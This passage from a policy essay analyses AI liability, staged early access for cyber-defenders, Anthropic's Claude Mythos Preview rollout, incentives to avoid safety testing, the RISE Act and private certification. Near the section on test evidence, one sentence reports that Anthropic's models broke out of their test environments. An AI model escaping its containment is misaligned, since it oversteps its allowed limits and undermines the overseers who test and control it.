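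Two modeling choices limit this result. Guerreiro and colleagues measure society's welfare using the regulator's beliefs, which makes a regulator's rule likely to do well. If the optimistic developer is right, the rule delays a good model without any benefit. The main 2026 model also assumes that the developer has already designed the algorithm. In the 2023 version, where the developer also chose how novel to make it, approval alone did not stop the developer from building something too risky. This suggests that a regulator with the power to approve releases would still need liability to influence what developers build.

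The two-stage rule also requires that the developer be able to reverse the release. If the developer can't, as with published weights, the rule becomes a single decision to allow or forbid the release. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well where developers know much more than regulators, broadly agree with them about the risks and can pay damages. Their case for testing and approval is strongest where those conditions don't hold.

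### Giving defenders a head start

A model that finds flaws in software is dangerous even if it works perfectly, because criminals can use it, not just the companies whose software has the flaws. Testing won't remove that danger, but the developer can choose who gets the model first.

*Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker that both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs whatever it finds, while the attacker needs to find only one flaw to break in. If the bank gets the AI model first, it has time to make repairs before an attack can begin. Liability, which falls on the bank as the AI model's user and not on the AI developer, determines how hard the bank works during that time.

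Making the bank pay for all the harm can lead it to spend too much on defence. An attacker that expects the bank to repair its software soon will hurry, which cancels out some of the benefit of the repairs. Suppose that moving from half liability to full liability makes the bank spend another $3 million on defence. This might prevent $5 million of expected harm if the attacker doesn't have the model yet, but only $2 million, less than the extra spending, if the attacker is already racing the bank.

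A longer window therefore calls for equal or higher liability, and in Gans's main case, where the bank starts with few flaws, full liability is best if the window is long enough. But people without early access have to wait for a useful model. If they lose enough by waiting, a shorter window with partial liability is better. Depending on these losses, the best policy may be to withhold the model, release it in stages or release it to everybody immediately. Gans also finds that when AI improves both sides' ability to search, staged access makes sense in more situations, though the windows don't necessarily get longer.

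*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) explains why defenders need the head start. A defender has to find the flaw, write a repair, test it and ship it, and wait for customers to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write a program that exploits it. Suppose each step takes a week with the new model and three weeks with the old one. If both sides have the new model, the attacker is ready after two weeks and the repair ships after four. If only the defender has it, the repair still ships after four weeks, but the attacker needs six.

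Shipping a repair also creates a risk, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw and then exploit it against customers who are slow to update. An early-access window for defenders that ends on the day the repair ships is therefore too short. Landolt and colleagues find that early access for defenders works better than either immediate public release or withholding the model from everyone. Their estimates of what each AI model can do come from a panel of language models, so the finding that early access works better deserves more confidence than any exact length for the window.

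### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried something close to this in April 2026. It decided not to make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations for defensive work on their own and open-source software. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and Anthropic also gave access to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June it invited about 150 more, including power, water and healthcare providers, and each had to meet its security requirements, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

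Anthropic called the model a "gated research preview". The release was unusual because Anthropic limited who could use the model, but the "research" label meant little. Anthropic priced the model at $25 per million input tokens (small chunks of text) and $125 per million output tokens, although it also committed up to $100 million in usage credits. A court that treated models as products would probably see this as commercial supply.

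Google let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it launched as "experimental", before publishing a model card. Anthropic did almost the reverse with Mythos Preview, publishing a long report on the model's capabilities and risks even though the public couldn't use it. Because ordinary people couldn't ask Mythos Preview about, for example, taking paracetamol for flu, Anthropic had far fewer kinds of injury to foresee. The people most at risk from the preview were those who might be hurt if a partner misused the model or let somebody steal it.

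Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing as a real example of beta testing, designed to produce information about risks before a wider release. Anthropic did plan to use the project's findings to inform the release of later models and their safeguards, but the partners' main job was to repair their own software, which is much closer to Gans's window.

Early results are encouraging. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared large American firms that had the model with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Independent researchers, who earn money by reporting flaws and did not have the model, moved to other companies' software. Those who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws there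 and about two and a half times as many elsewhere.

It is less clear that Project Glasswing prevented attacks. Mosk found that the share of the firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4%, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. More than doubling the number of disclosed flaws would by itself cut the share by more than half. The unchanged number does ease the worry that more disclosures would give attackers new targets. Mosk also could not observe whether customers installed the repairs, and Chinese firms follow different disclosure rules.

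Critics think Anthropic gave too few organisations access. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* calls the restrictions excessive and probably counterproductive for security in the long run. R Street Institute's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster not new* warns that banks, hospitals and utilities remain vulnerable while they wait for the best tools. This vulnerability is the cost of delay in Gans's model, and it falls mostly on organisations that were not invited.

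OpenAI chose to offer broader access through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which checks the identity of people who want stronger security tools. The programme has grown to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026). Broader access helps more defenders, but it also gives criminals more chances to obtain the tools.

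None of this shows that liability caused Anthropic's caution. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think* quotes a statement in Anthropic's report that its safety policy did not require the restriction. Anthropic may have worried about lawsuits, its reputation, the government or the harm itself, and each of these would have been a reason for the restriction.

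### When test results become evidence

Liability can also give a developer a reason not to look for problems. Ramakrishnan points out that test records can support punitive damages and help a victim prove that the product caused her injury. Publishing the results makes that evidence easier to find.

The idea draws on the law of toxic chemicals. Ramakrishnan cites *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), in which the law professor Wendy Wagner examined the rule that a victim must prove that a chemical caused her illness. If nobody has studied the chemical, she may have no way to prove it, so the rule can reward a manufacturer for not doing the research.

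The same thing could happen at Brindle. Suppose there is a 25% chance that its model has a flaw that would cause $40 million of harm. A test that would find the flaw costs $0.2 million, and fixing it costs $6 million. If Brindle doesn't run the test, victims will struggle to prove their case and will recover only a tenth of their losses. If Brindle finds the flaw and ignores it, victims can use its records to recover half their losses, and perhaps punitive damages as well.

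Brindle would therefore fix any flaw it found, and testing would cost it an expected $1.7 million, compared with $1 million if it didn't test. So Brindle doesn't test, even though spending that $1.7 million would prevent $10 million of expected harm.

Strict liability wouldn't solve this. Ramakrishnan points out that evidence of bad behaviour would still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Evidence of causation would be even more damaging to the developer, because the victim would no longer also have to prove carelessness. Under negligence, at least, failing to test can itself count as careless.

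Makers of cars, chemicals and household goods have similar reasons to avoid bad news about their products, but regulators can require them to test or report. AI developers face far fewer such requirements. They also employ many of the people who understand the technology best, so if they don't look for a new danger, there may be nobody else who can.

The main reply is that test records can also show that a developer took care. In its answer to the Raine family's lawsuit, for example, OpenAI said that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including "state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health", and that the model had passed. The family alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a single week. A developer that had done no testing could not have made OpenAI's argument and would have struggled to answer the family's allegation.

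This reply works best for tests that a developer expects to pass. A good result is useful in court, and so is a bad one if the developer fixed the problem. The reply applies less to open-ended searches for unknown dangers, which may be the most valuable searches for a new technology, because a jury is unlikely to blame a company for skipping a test that no other company runs.

Developers sometimes publish damaging findings, as Anthropic did after its models broke out of their test environments. So the fear of creating evidence isn't decisive for every company, though outsiders can't count the tests that companies decided not to run.

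One remedy is for courts to require a developer that didn't test its model to prove that the model did not cause the harm, as California's highest court required of the motel that had no lifeguard. Victims might then recover half of their losses instead of a tenth. If they did, Brindle would test its model, because not testing would cost it $5 million.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages when a developer injures someone and had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent evaluators. In Brindle's case, damages would have to rise by more than 70% to make testing the cheaper choice. Ramakrishnan also suggests that after a catastrophe, directors and senior managers who had not hired independent evaluators could have to pay personally, so that the company's bankruptcy would not protect them.

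Ramakrishnan doubts that even this would be enough. A developer facing a ruinous claim might rush out its next model in the hope of earning enough to survive, since it can't lose more than it has. In 2024 he argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. He now thinks the law must also require developers to investigate risks before release and give independent parties the power to check. Guerreiro and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They worry that developers are too optimistic about the risks, while Ramakrishnan worries that developers would rather not know about them.

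### The RISE Act: immunity for published documentation

Another way to encourage disclosure is to reward it. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. The bill would protect developers whose tools are used by "learned professionals", licensed practitioners such as doctors and lawyers who exercise their own judgement.

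To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card and a specification of how it intends the model to behave, and give professionals clear documentation of the model's known limits and failures. It would have to keep all of these up to date. In return, a client injured by the tool's error could sue the professional but not the developer, unless the developer had been reckless or dishonest.

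In the cases it covers, the bill would let a developer defend itself with a published list of failures that could otherwise be used against it. It would also place responsibility on a professional who can often use the information. A pharmacist who reads that Brindle's model gets doses wrong can look up the dose before advising a customer. The bill would not apply to Brindle's subscriber with flu, who uses the chatbot without a professional, and Brindle could still be liable to her.

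No agency would approve the documents in advance. A court would examine them after somebody had been hurt and the developer had claimed its immunity. The parties would then argue about whether the developer had left something out of the documents, and the developer would hold most of the evidence.

The main objection is that the bill rewards developers more for disclosing a danger than for removing it. Brindle could publish a notice that its model gets one dose in fifty wrong, decline to build the drug table and keep its immunity, as long as a court didn't consider this reckless. A duty to list *known* failures also gives developers little reason to look for new ones, because a developer that had barely tested its model could publish a short, truthful list. The bill would work better if it also set a minimum standard for testing.

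### Certification in return for protection

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, proposed a more demanding exchange in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would authorise private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers that met them. Joining would be voluntary. A certified developer would be protected from tort claims over harm that customers caused by misusing its models.

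The government would oversee the private bodies that check developers. These specialist bodies could update their standards faster than a legislature, and could look at what a developer does as well as what it publishes. They would also reduce the problem of incriminating records, because a developer could show the certifier its worst test results without losing its protection, provided it dealt with the results properly.

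One objection is that developers would choose their own examiner, and if several bodies compete for their business, the one with the easiest standards may attract the most. Government oversight is supposed to prevent this, but the government would need enough expertise to notice when an examiner's standards are too low.

Even an honest certifier might find it hard to be independent. Ramakrishnan observes that former employees of the big AI companies founded many of the leading independent testing organisations and make up much of their staff. Many of these people probably still have friends at their old companies, and perhaps shares in them. The organisations also depend on the companies' goodwill for access to the models. Certification could remove that dependence by making access a condition of protection, but it wouldn't do much about the friendships or the shares.

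The exchange also depends on developers expecting to face liability without it. Brindle will accept a standard that costs $12 million if it otherwise expects to pay $30 million a year over misuse, but it will decline if it expects to pay only $2 million because victims can rarely trace the harm to its model. The open-weight developers who are hardest to sue would therefore have the least reason to join, although their models may be the easiest to misuse.

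If the certifier made a mistake, the developer's protection from lawsuits would leave victims to bear the losses. Someone injured by a criminal who used a certified model could sue only the criminal, who probably has no money. A legislature could require certified developers to contribute to a compensation fund, which would pay victims without a lawsuit and keep some of the incentive to prevent misuse.

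Much would also depend on what counts as misuse. OpenAI has described Adam Raine's conversations about suicide as misuse because its terms forbade them. If certification protected a developer from liability for every use its terms prohibited, the developer could widen its immunity by adding a line to those terms. The law would need its own definition of misuse, such as a deliberate attempt to harm someone else.
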